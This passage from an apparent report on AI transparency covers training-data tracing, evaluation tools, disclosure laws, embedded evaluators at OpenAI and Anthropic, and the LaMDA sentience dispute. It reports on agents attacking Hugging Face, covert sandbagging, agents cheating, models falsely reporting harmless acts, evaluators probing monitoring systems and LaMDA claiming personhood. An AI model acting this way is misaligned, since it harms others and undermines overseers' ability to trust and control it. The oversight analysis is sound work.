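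Ai2 also built OLMoTrace, a public tool for tracing a model's answers to its training data (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025). The tool finds the longest stretches of an OLMo model's answer that occur word for word in the training data, then retrieves the documents containing them and ranks those documents by relevance. The search is fast because Ai2 has sorted every position in the training data alphabetically by the text that follows it. Doubling the text adds only about one comparison to a search, so finding a phrase among a trillion tokens takes roughly 40 comparisons. In one of Ai2's examples, the model wrote "I'm going on an adventure" in a Tolkien-style story, and the tool found the same sentence in fan fiction about hobbits.

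Exact matching fails when the model changes the words. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code whose variables the researchers had renamed. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of seven tokens, which rarely contained a renamed variable. In snippets longer than 15 tokens, the new names broke the code into short fragments that many documents shared, and the true source no longer ranked first. Exact matching would have the same problem with a paraphrased news story or an idea translated from another language.

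A match also doesn't prove that the document caused the answer, as Ai2 cautions. The model might have produced the same sentence from many similar ones. To establish the cause, a researcher would have to retrain the model without the document and compare the results, which is far too expensive to do routinely with a large model. Still, OLMoTrace would have let a researcher look up LaMDA's answer about Sally and the marble in seconds.

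### Public tools for studying behaviour

Outsiders can study how most commercial models behave, but not the data they were trained on. Google's Language Interpretability Tool, released in 2020, was an early attempt to make studying behaviour easier. A user loads a model and a set of examples into a web page, changes a word, and compares the outputs. For example, the user might replace "he" with "she" in a film review and see whether the predicted sentiment changes. The tool can also highlight which words most influenced a prediction, but this requires access to the model's internal calculations, which customers who pay to send a model questions usually don't have.

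Newer tools are better suited to chatbots and agents. One is Inspect, a free framework for testing models from different developers, which the UK AI Security Institute released in 2024. A researcher supplies the tasks, the steps or tools the model may use, and a scoring method. Inspect runs the test and keeps a detailed log. Publishing the code and the log makes a score much more convincing than reporting a percentage alone, because anyone who doubts it can see every answer and rerun the test.

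Anthropic released Petri in October 2025 to look for misbehaviour that no fixed test covers. A researcher describes a situation in ordinary language, such as an assistant discovering fraud at the company that uses it. One AI model then plays the users and simulates the tools over many turns, while another scores the conversations for problems such as deception. In an early trial with 14 models and 111 scenarios, Anthropic found that models sometimes tried to report plainly harmless acts, such as putting sugar in sweets, as wrongdoing. An outsider can run Petri on a model from one of Anthropic's competitors without that company's help. The scoring model has its own blind spots, so researchers should read the most important transcripts themselves.

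Docent, a tool from the non-profit laboratory Transluce, helps researchers read transcripts of an AI agent's work. A researcher uploads the transcripts and asks a question, such as where the agent cheated, and language models search them and group similar cases. This can reveal that an agent failed because the tester forgot to install a program, not because the agent lacked the skill. However, developers rarely publish the full transcripts from their own safety tests.

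In December 2025, OpenAI described a set of monitorability evaluations, which measure how well an observer can detect what a model is doing by reading its chain of thought. In one kind of test, OpenAI asks the same question with and without a hint. If the hint changes the answer, a monitor should be able to tell from the chain of thought that the model used it. Monitors that read the chain of thought did much better than monitors given only actions and final answers. Outsiders can apply the method to open-weight models, but OpenAI usually shows customers only a summary of the chain of thought, which may omit the evidence the test needs, so independent researchers can't easily confirm the company's finding that covert sandbagging by Astra is hard to detect.

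### How much companies disclose about data

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, produced by researchers mainly at Stanford, MIT and Princeton, scores companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. Two researchers score each question separately, and companies can then dispute the results. In the latest edition, from 2025, the average score fell to 41 from 58 the year before. This was partly because the test was harder, as 55 questions were new and others were stricter. Companies also cooperated less. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of those contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74%.

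Training data was among the weakest areas. Twelve questions cover how a company acquired its data, including its main licensed sources and how it paid data workers. Five cover the data's size, languages and subject areas, whether any third party has direct access to it, and whether outsiders could replicate it.

| Company and model | How it acquired data | Properties of the data |
|---|---|---|
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | 100% | 100% |
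| AI21 Labs, Jamba 1.6 | 92% | 0% |
| Writer, Palmyra X5 | 58% | 40% |
| Meta, Llama 4 | 33% | 20% |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | 33% | 0% |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | 25% | 0% |
| OpenAI, o3 | 8% | 0% |
| xAI, Grok 3 | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all 13 companies | 31% | 15% |

Google's score is striking because its 2022 paper gave the size of LaMDA's training data and a rough breakdown by source. Three years later, Google disclosed neither for Gemini 2.5, a far more widely used model. Meta's low scores show that releasing a model's weights doesn't guarantee openness about its data. The index covers only companies, so its average doesn't reflect the most open non-profit developers, such as Ai2.

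### What California and the European Union require

California has required developers to publish information about training data since 1 January 2026. Under California's *Civil Code section 3111*, a developer must post a "high-level summary" of its datasets before offering a generative AI system, or a substantial modification of one, to Californians. The law applies to systems released since the start of 2022 and lists twelve topics:

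- the sources or owners of the datasets
- how they serve the system's purpose
- the number of data points, for which a range is enough
- the types of data points
- whether they include material under copyright, trademark or patent
- whether the developer bought or licensed them
- whether they include personal information
- whether they include aggregate consumer information
- how and why the developer cleaned or modified them
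- when the data was collected
- when the developer first used them
- whether the developer used synthetic data, meaning data generated by a program

The law exempts systems used only for security or for flying aircraft, and those made for national security and available only to federal bodies. The National Law Review notes that the law's definition of training includes testing, validation and fine-tuning, so a developer can't describe only the pre-training data. But the list of required disclosures doesn't cover overlap between training data and tests. A developer may satisfy some items with little more than a yes or no, and section 3111 itself sets no penalty for a vague answer.

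Article 53 of the European Union's AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of its training content, using an official template. The requirement took effect in August 2025 for new models, while older ones have until August 2027. The European Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

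In the template, the developer names its large public datasets and describes its licensed, scraped, user and synthetic data. For websites it scraped itself, it must list the top 10% of domain names by amount of content, though smaller companies can list fewer. Under this rule, Google would probably have had to name the largest forums in LaMDA's training data. Other answers are very coarse. The middle bracket for the amount of text runs from one billion to ten trillion tokens, so LaMDA would be in the same bracket as a model trained on a thousandth as much data. A copyright owner can look for her publisher's site in the list of domains, but a researcher still couldn't search the training data for an exam question.

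### Reasons for withholding data

Elon Musk's company xAI sued California at the end of 2025 to block AB 2013, the state's training-data disclosure law. The company called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and argued that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public" (Bloomberg Government, *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law (1)*, 2025). It also argues that the law unconstitutionally compels it to speak (Simpson, *xAI v. Bonta*, 2026). A federal judge refused to suspend the law in March 2026, finding that xAI had not shown it was likely to win (PPC Land, *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, 2026). The company appealed, calling the decision "flawed from top to bottom" (Moreno, *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, 2026). The campaign group CAIDP, which supports the law,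 expected the appeals court to rule later in the year and said OpenAI and Anthropic were already working to comply (*Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, 2026).

The trade-secret argument is strongest for the exact data recipe, because developers spend heavily to learn which data to keep and in what proportions, and a competitor could copy that for free. The argument is much weaker for a list of languages or a size range. IBM disclosed all of the data items in the transparency index and still sells its models. But it had less to lose than OpenAI, since one of its Granite models cost only about $10 million in total, by IBM's own account.

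Copyright suits give companies a more practical reason to keep their training data secret. Wan and colleagues think this litigation discourages openness about data, and Anthropic's settlement with authors over pirated books cost it $1.5 billion. Its lawyers would have reason to object to publishing a detailed list of sources while such a case was open. But authors need that list to find out whether a company used their work, so the public has little reason to accept fear of liability as a justification for secrecy. A legal duty to disclose is also fairer than voluntary disclosure, because a company that volunteers its sources gives evidence to people who might sue it, while more secretive competitors avoid that risk.

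Releasing a full dataset creates a serious risk of misuse, because it may contain private information and could help attackers find material that the developer had filtered out of the model's answers. A summary carries little of this risk. Companies also apply the security argument selectively. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic and Google cite security as a reason for not answering some questions, yet both disclose how they protect their weights from theft.

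The researchers argue that a test score means little if nobody knows what data the model was trained on. In *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a brief supporting California, the Knight First Amendment Institute adds that the public needs this information to make decisions as consumers and citizens. In a statement on the case, *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built*, one of the institute's lawyers objected to letting AI companies decide what the public learns about their systems.

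A developer could answer many questions about its training data without publishing it. It already has both the data and the test questions, so it could measure how much of each test overlaps with the data, then report the percentage and the method. It could also let researchers submit a sentence and learn how often it occurs, without showing them the documents, or let an outside evaluator search the data confidentially on site. Reporting the overlap would reveal almost nothing about how the model was trained. The main drawback would be embarrassment if the overlap were large.

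## Outside evaluators inside the company

A developer that won't publish its training data or internal records can still show them to a few outsiders. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic began doing this with embedded evaluators, who work in the company's offices and on its computers. The public learns what they found from a report, which the company can usually redact before publication. How far readers can rely on the report depends a lot on the terms the evaluators accepted before they saw anything.

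### From testing models to studying companies

For years, outside evaluators mostly sent prompts to unreleased models and studied the answers. OpenAI says it began giving outsiders early checkpoints with GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. The team that later became METR tested GPT-4 under a confidentiality agreement. The team didn't get the final version and couldn't train the model further to bring out hidden abilities, so it said it could not yet reliably judge the risks of the model OpenAI was launching.

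Access to the models then improved. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that surveys AI companies about safety, that outside testers of its o3 model had received early checkpoints and the final launch candidates. But even a tester with the right checkpoint needs the company's internal records to find out whether training rewarded the model for cheating, or what the model did while the company's engineers were using it.

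METR gradually gained more access to Anthropic's internal work. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts of its argument so METR could check whether the public version left out anything important. In March 2026, METR red-teamed the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, according to METR's *Featured Research*.

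For its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR then examined several companies' most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and wrote a private report for each company. METR could disclose non-public information only with the company's approval. Terms like these can leave an evaluator unable to tell the public the most important things it learned.

### Six days at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the company let two people from METR and one from another non-profit investigate on site. OpenAI first gave them two days, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

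Outside evaluators learned things during the visits that nobody could have learned by prompting a finished model. METR's report of 26 August described about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joining the attack. Reading all of those items at 30 seconds each would take about 580 hours, but three people working eight-hour days for six days have only 144. The team gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which it acknowledged had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote afterwards that these agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

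Mother Jones called the result "not exactly a complete study", which is fair. It was still much better than having only OpenAI's account of its own accident. The main constraint was time, which OpenAI controlled.

### The terms of the 2026 agreements

That summer METR also ran a pilot at OpenAI with Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on controlling AI systems that might misbehave. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher from each group examined the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. They had escorts on site, and their OpenAI-issued devices never left the premises, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They found vulnerabilities, and OpenAI says it has patched all those that affected its production safeguards. METR and Redwood have not verified the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report, of which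 the public got a broad summary.

Anthropic announced a much wider arrangement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to a Reuters report published by CNA. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices.

METR has the highest of three tiers of access that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge in public. Those in the highest tier also get employee-like access. SecureBio, in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. So when a developer says that outsiders have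 reviewed its work, it matters whether they could have published a critical review without permission.

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo will study whether models could covertly work against their developers. It plans to assess four claims:

- training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions
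- strong tests and red teaming do not bring out such behaviour
- models have not attempted it during internal use
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it

Transluce will judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. METR can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI and METR have also tentatively agreed on a second, broader review of the monitoring system, but haven't settled its scope.

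Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. It will publish some of what it learns, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. thezvi compared this to contract work, which seems right. The arrangement may make OpenAI's models safer, but it isn't an independent check on the company.

The terms differ most in how much the evaluators can tell the public:

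| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People and time | One researcher from each group, three weeks | Six people | Six people, four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Systems and data | Internal code and documentation | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessors see, but no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, test results and records of flagged behaviour | A handful of models with raw chains of thought, selected tests, past transcripts and safety case documents |
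| Staff | Some technical staff | About 15 interviews in a separate METR study | Staff OpenAI selects; others only after involving OpenAI | Researchers OpenAI has approved |
| Control of publication | Broad summary only, by agreement | METR publishes without approval | Apollo publishes two reports after redaction | Transluce has editorial control but can't publish results on internal-only models |
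| What the company may redact | Sensitive information | Narrowly defined information | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| May evaluators disclose redactions? | Not independently | Yes, and they may question them publicly | Yes, including the effect on their conclusions | Yes, if the restrictions meaningfully affected their conclusions |

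METR and Redwood accepted the weakest terms on disclosure and said they expected more transparency in future evaluations. If evaluators can't mention a redaction, they may publish a summary that is true in every sentence but leads readers to badly underestimate the problem. The later agreements mostly fix this.

Transluce cannot publish findings about internal-only models. If it had found something alarming in GPT-6.1 Astra before OpenAI held that model back, it would have had to leave the result out of its public report. However, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board will receive the complete, unredacted findings.

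### Approved conversations and attestations

Evaluators also need to talk to staff, because documents don't record everything. An engineer can tell them which test nobody trusts, or which folder to open. OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may speak to. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to employees not yet on the approved list.

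OpenAI has a legitimate reason for the rule, since a casual conversation could reveal trade secrets unrelated to safety. But the rule works badly for an employee who thinks her managers have reached the wrong conclusion. She may not be on the list, and she can't approach the evaluators without OpenAI finding out.

Apollo also needs an attestation, a formal confirmation from OpenAI, before it can publish information from a conversation with an employee, unless it can establish that information independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

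Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a weekend. She might be misremembering, so it is sensible to ask the company for formal confirmation, which is better evidence than a casual remark. Apollo could also look for the monitor's logs and publish what they show. But if OpenAI declined to confirm it and Apollo couldn't get the logs, readers might learn only that the company had refused to confirm something. That refusal would do OpenAI little harm unless somebody noticed it and kept asking.

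Transluce has the clearest published procedure for disputes. It first raises disagreements about access or redactions with its contact at OpenAI, and can then escalate them to executives and the Safety and Security Committee. If that isn't enough, it can approach the committee directly. Transluce will publicly report what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how that affected its conclusions.

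Sending the committee an unredacted report may be the best part of OpenAI's terms. A director who receives the evaluators' full text doesn't have to rely on a manager's summary, or on luck, as the directors did when Microsoft tested GPT-4 without approval. But the committee is part of OpenAI's governance, so Transluce has no outside arbitrator to appeal to.

### Altman's pledge

On 12 September, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators, with "employee-like access". Ten days later, OpenAI published four areas for outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles include time for the company to fix problems before findings are published. This delay makes sense for a security flaw, because publishing it immediately would help attackers.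 But for a finding that bears on a launch, a delay could mean the public hears about it after the product is on sale.

Critics of the November terms pointed to specific kinds of access that were missing. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four groups really seemed able to talk to staff. Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI had dismissed that autumn, called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back. Korbak had been the technical contact for outside evaluators during the Hugging Face investigation, so he knew what such work required, though he was also in a dispute with his former employer.

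Another of the three, Mikita Balesni, described outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access during his last week at the company. In a statement that thezvi quotes, he wrote that he asked colleagues why anyone was negotiating when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and that nobody had a good answer.

OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use, chosen because they matter most for assessing safety claims.

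The critics are right about the pledge. The best evidence comes from Transluce, which says its access is "not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access and has no obvious reason to belittle its own project. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed in October. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, goes further, arguing that a truly independent investigation wouldn't let the company control so much of what assessors examine.

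That standard is probably too strict for a first attempt. Apollo should learn far more in four months inside the company than it did in the three days it had to test GPT-6 Astra. A more serious gap is that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, as thezvi points out. A model could pass every test even if managers skipped a required review.

### The White House Accord and audit laws

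OpenAI linked its November agreements to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed with President Trump on 29 September. According to OpenAI, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the signatories agreed to independent assessments of their safety controls. OpenAI's agreements may well satisfy that promise. It is weaker than Altman's, because an outsider can assess a company's controls without an employee's access. The accord is also voluntary and legally unenforceable, so a company that broke it would mainly risk its reputation and its relations with the White House.

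A law is a firmer basis for outside evaluation than a voluntary pilot, which a company can let expire after an embarrassing report. California requires large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing a model's risks, although it doesn't require them to use any. Illinois has gone further with an audit law. But an audit requirement doesn't by itself settle whether the auditor can interview staff privately or read their messages, and the argument over OpenAI's terms shows how much those details matter.

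Courts may give the public another way to get at internal records. California sued OpenAI shortly before the company announced its assessors. The state's attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". Those allegations are unproven. If the case proceeds, the state's lawyers may be able to demand documents without OpenAI choosing who reads them.

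### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of new AI. A large enough speedup could cause dangerous abilities to appear faster than anyone could prepare for them. The assessment shows that an outsider with broad access can learn a great deal, though little of it may reach the public.

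METR's work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR held about 15 interviews and studied data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI, according to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free.

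METR measured progress using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. It found that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. METR said this number may be lower because Anthropic's older scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models are.

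METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. It wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Most of METR's team agreed with the estimate of twice as fast, but some did not.

Explaining the speed-up was harder. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Part of the evidence came from employees using the most capable internal model, who reported being about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. If they were right, the company might be expected to progress much more than twice as fast. Either the employees overestimate the benefit, or much of the extra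 work goes into things that don't limit progress. METR found these reports hard to interpret.

METR also looked for bottlenecks, such as a shortage of data or computing power, that would stop progress over the next 12 months, and found no evidence of a significant one. It wasn't confident about this because its view of several bottlenecks had changed more than once as it received more detail, according to the German reprint in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*.

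Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but wrote that Anthropic had "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions. The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR said the public therefore had to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal.

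The redactions weaken the finding about bottlenecks most. Outsiders can't repeat the tests on unreleased models, but they can roughly check the trend in benchmark scores against public ones. They have almost no way to check whether Anthropic will hit a bottleneck next year. METR changed its mind about this after seeing more detail, so readers who see none of that detail have good reason to stay unsure.

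Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its Responsible Scaling Officer, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would make the risks worse. The concern about risk is a stronger reason than ordinary commercial secrecy, because a report warning about rapid progress shouldn't help speed it up. But it is also convenient for a company that was planning to sell shares to the public that month. Outsiders can't tell how many of the redacted passages would have helped a competitor without seeing them.

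McCandlish added that this project was separate from the embedded programme, which Anthropic announced while the study was under way. That programme allows only narrowly defined redactions, and METR's next report should be a good test of how narrow they are in practice.

### When the evaluator disagrees with the company

METR had already disagreed with Anthropic in public that spring. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) found that the evidence did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that METR considered too small and badly framed, and had counted a missing answer as a "no" when summarising the results. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the danger from AI that greatly speeds up research before it can do all of it.

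METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because it had other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had automated any key field of research. It said it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. METR published both its original review and an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, so readers could see what the criticism had changed. But the reviews came out in May, three months after Anthropic released the model, and the criticism did not influence the launch.

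The disagreement over Anthropic's August risk report mattered more, because it was about whether the company's models had crossed a threshold in its own policy. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models had been low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

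Much of this seems to have been about whether AI had doubled the speed of Anthropic's research. In the public report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but put the speedup at less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in the private version. It gave a central estimate just below two and thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that it was plausible the true figure was above two. Using numbers from the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

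Anthropic's public sentence wasn't false, but a reader would have thought the company was safely below the line when its own staff thought it might be over. No available measurement is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, and METR's later estimate had an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Anyone who saw only the public text would have had trouble noticing the problem, which is probably the best argument for letting an outsider read both versions.

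By November, METR's Ajeya Cotra thought the evidence showed that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its policy, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. McCandlish said that in the following weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stood against the policy. Anthropic still decides whether it has crossed its own threshold, but it must now do so after a well-informed outsider has published a different answer.

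The published terms at both companies let evaluators criticise, and OpenAI's also let them complain to directors, but neither company's terms let them stop a training run or a launch. One reason not to give evaluators a veto is that they would then share responsibility for every release they allowed, and might become reluctant to admit later that they had missed something. But these terms allow a company to proceed even after losing the argument.

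A company can also avoid a disagreement by narrowing the questions evaluators examine. Midway through METR's study, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so there is no reason to assume the answer would have been embarrassing. But a company can easily make claims about this division, and outsiders can't verify them.

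The evaluators have their own reasons to stay on good terms with developers. One member of METR's team discussed a job with Anthropic while the two organisations were in close contact, and turned down an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. It also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Developers could ease that worry by agreeing at the start to several years of access, so that an evaluator wouldn't lose access after a harsh first report.

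## The LaMDA dispute: an employee's claim and the company's answer

In 2022, Blake Lemoine, a software engineer in Google's Responsible AI organisation, disagreed with the company about its chatbot LaMDA. He believed that LaMDA was sentient, meaning it could have feelings or experiences of its own. Google rejected the claim and later dismissed him. Lemoine had no agreement with Google that let him publish his reasons, as METR had when it disagreed with Anthropic in 2026. His evidence was weak, but Google published very little evidence for its position.

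### From testing for hate speech to dismissal

Lemoine had worked at Google for about seven years, mostly on search, and had helped develop an algorithm to remove bias from machine learning systems. In autumn 2021 he began testing whether LaMDA produced discriminatory or hateful speech, as Tiku reported in *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life* (2022), the *Washington Post* article that made the case public. While discussing religion with the model, he noticed replies about its rights and personhood and decided to pursue them.

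An exchange about Isaac Asimov's third law of robotics particularly impressed Lemoine. The law tells a robot to protect itself unless this conflicts with human orders or safety, and Lemoine objected to it because he thought it made robots into slaves. LaMDA asked him how a butler differs from a slave. He answered that a butler gets paid, and LaMDA replied that it didn't need money because it was an AI. Lemoine took this reply as a sign that LaMDA was self-aware about its needs.

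On 28 March 2022 Lemoine held four conversations with LaMDA, and two days later a colleague he has not named held five more. They edited all nine into a single interview and put it in an internal document, *Is LaMDA Sentient?* (Lemoine, 2022), which Lemoine shared with senior executives in April. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice-president, and Jen Gennai, the head of the Responsible Innovation team, looked into the claim and rejected it.

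In *The Economist* on 9 June, Agüera y Arcas argued that neural networks were moving towards consciousness and described feeling "the ground shift under my feet" as he talked to LaMDA. His rejection of the employee's claim therefore carries a little more weight than one from somebody who had always found the idea of machine consciousness absurd.

Lemoine then took the matter outside Google. He spoke to a representative of the House Judiciary Committee about what he considered unethical conduct at the company. He also invited a lawyer to meet LaMDA, though he later insisted that he had only made the introduction and that the chatbot had retained the lawyer itself (Lodewick, 2022, *Google's suspended AI engineer corrects the record*). In early June he let Tiku try the model at his home. He told an interviewer that he had also given a US senator's office documents he described as evidence of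 religious discrimination by Google (Deccan Herald, 2022).

The day after he handed over those documents, Monday 6 June, Google put him on paid leave for violating its confidentiality policy. Before he lost access to his account, he emailed a list of 200 people at Google who worked on machine learning, with the subject line "LaMDA is sentient". Nobody replied. The *Post* published its story on 11 June, and Lemoine put the interview online the same day. Google dismissed him on 22 July. Kantrowitz reported in *Google Fires Blake Lemoine, Engineer Who Called Its AI Sentient* (2022) that Lemoine announced the dismissal within hours while recording a podcast.

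### Google's reasons

Google gave one set of reasons for rejecting the claim and another for dismissing Lemoine. Spokesman Brian Gabriel told the *Post* that a team including ethicists and technologists had reviewed the claim under the company's AI Principles and told Lemoine there was no evidence that LaMDA was sentient and "lots of evidence against it". Gabriel said such systems imitate the kinds of exchanges found in millions of sentences. A spokeswoman quoted by The Conversation (2022) said LaMDA tends to follow prompts and leading questions. Google also said that hundreds of its researchers and engineers had talked to the model and that it knew of nobody else making such sweeping claims, according to Business Insider's *The transcript used as evidence that a Google AI was sentient*.

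Google said it dismissed Lemoine for persistently violating its employment and data security policies, including the duty to safeguard product information (Dawn's *Google fires software engineer who claimed its AI chatbot is sentient* (2022) carried the Reuters report). By this account, he was fired for his disclosures rather than his beliefs. The known facts support the charge that he broke confidentiality, since he had shown a reporter an unreleased model and published a document headed "Privileged & Confidential, Need to Know". But Google did not specify in its statement which disclosures it meant, and it also called his beliefs "wholly unfounded" there, so the two reasons were easy to confuse.

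### How Google trained LaMDA to converse

After pre-training LaMDA, Google used human ratings to make it better at conversation. The *LaMDA* paper describes how crowdworkers held 6,400 dialogues with it. Five other workers then judged each reply on three qualities:

- A sensible reply makes sense in context and doesn't contradict anything said earlier.
- A specific reply fits the particular conversation. If a user says she loves Eurovision, "Me too" fails because it could follow almost anything.
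- An interesting reply is likely to catch someone's attention or arouse curiosity, or is unexpected, witty or insightful.

A reply passed on a given quality if at least three of the five workers said yes. Google then trained LaMDA to predict these ratings for its own replies. At each turn the model generated several candidates, discarded any that fell below a safety threshold, and ranked the others with this formula:

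score = 3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

Each P is the model's estimate of the probability that a reply has that quality. Suppose LaMDA has called itself a person and the user asks whether it gets lonely. One candidate reply, that a program can't be lonely, contradicts the earlier statement, so its probabilities might be 0.5, 0.6 and 0.2, for a score of 2.3. Another candidate, which describes going for days without company, might have probabilities of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.6, for a score of 3.8, and would be chosen. These numbers are invented, but the formula does favour a vivid answer that stays in character.

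The score doesn't measure whether LaMDA's statements about itself are true. Google separately trained the model to support factual claims with sources, but excluded claims made on behalf of an "improvised persona", such as "I baked three cakes last week". Lemoine's interview has many such statements. LaMDA told him that it enjoyed spending time with friends and family and meditated every day. It also said that it sometimes went days without talking to anyone and started to feel lonely, but shortly afterwards said that it didn't experience that kind of separation.

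Google described the paper as a recipe for building such models, not an account of a final version. The interface Lemoine used also hid which model he was talking to, so its training may have differed in detail from the paper's description.

### Why the answers matched the questions

In its first line of the interview, LaMDA introduced itself as a friendly and helpful "automatic language model for dialog applications". In his fourth message, Lemoine said he assumed it wanted more people at Google to know it was sentient, and asked whether that was true. "Absolutely", it replied, adding that it wanted everyone to understand it was a person. Last Week in AI's *LaMDA's Sentience is Nonsense* singled out this opening in its critique.

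The question suggests its own answer, and agreeing is the easiest way for LaMDA to continue the conversation sensibly. Once it has agreed, the training described above discourages later replies that contradict the first. Google had already found that the model needed very little steering to take on a role. Researchers got it to play Mount Everest by adding one greeting in which it introduced itself as the mountain. Crowdworkers judged 91% of its replies consistent with the role, which shows that LaMDA can describe itself consistently even when the description is false.

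Lemoine asked LaMDA some sceptical questions, including whether he might be projecting human qualities onto it and how he could tell that it really felt what it described. LaMDA responded that anyone who looked at its programming would find variables that tracked its emotions. Lemoine correctly replied that this wasn't so easy, because nobody knew how to find feelings among billions of weights. But he also told LaMDA that the purpose of the conversation was to convince more engineers that it was a person. Because LaMDA was trained to fit its replies to the conversation, this was in effect a clear instruction to present itself as one.

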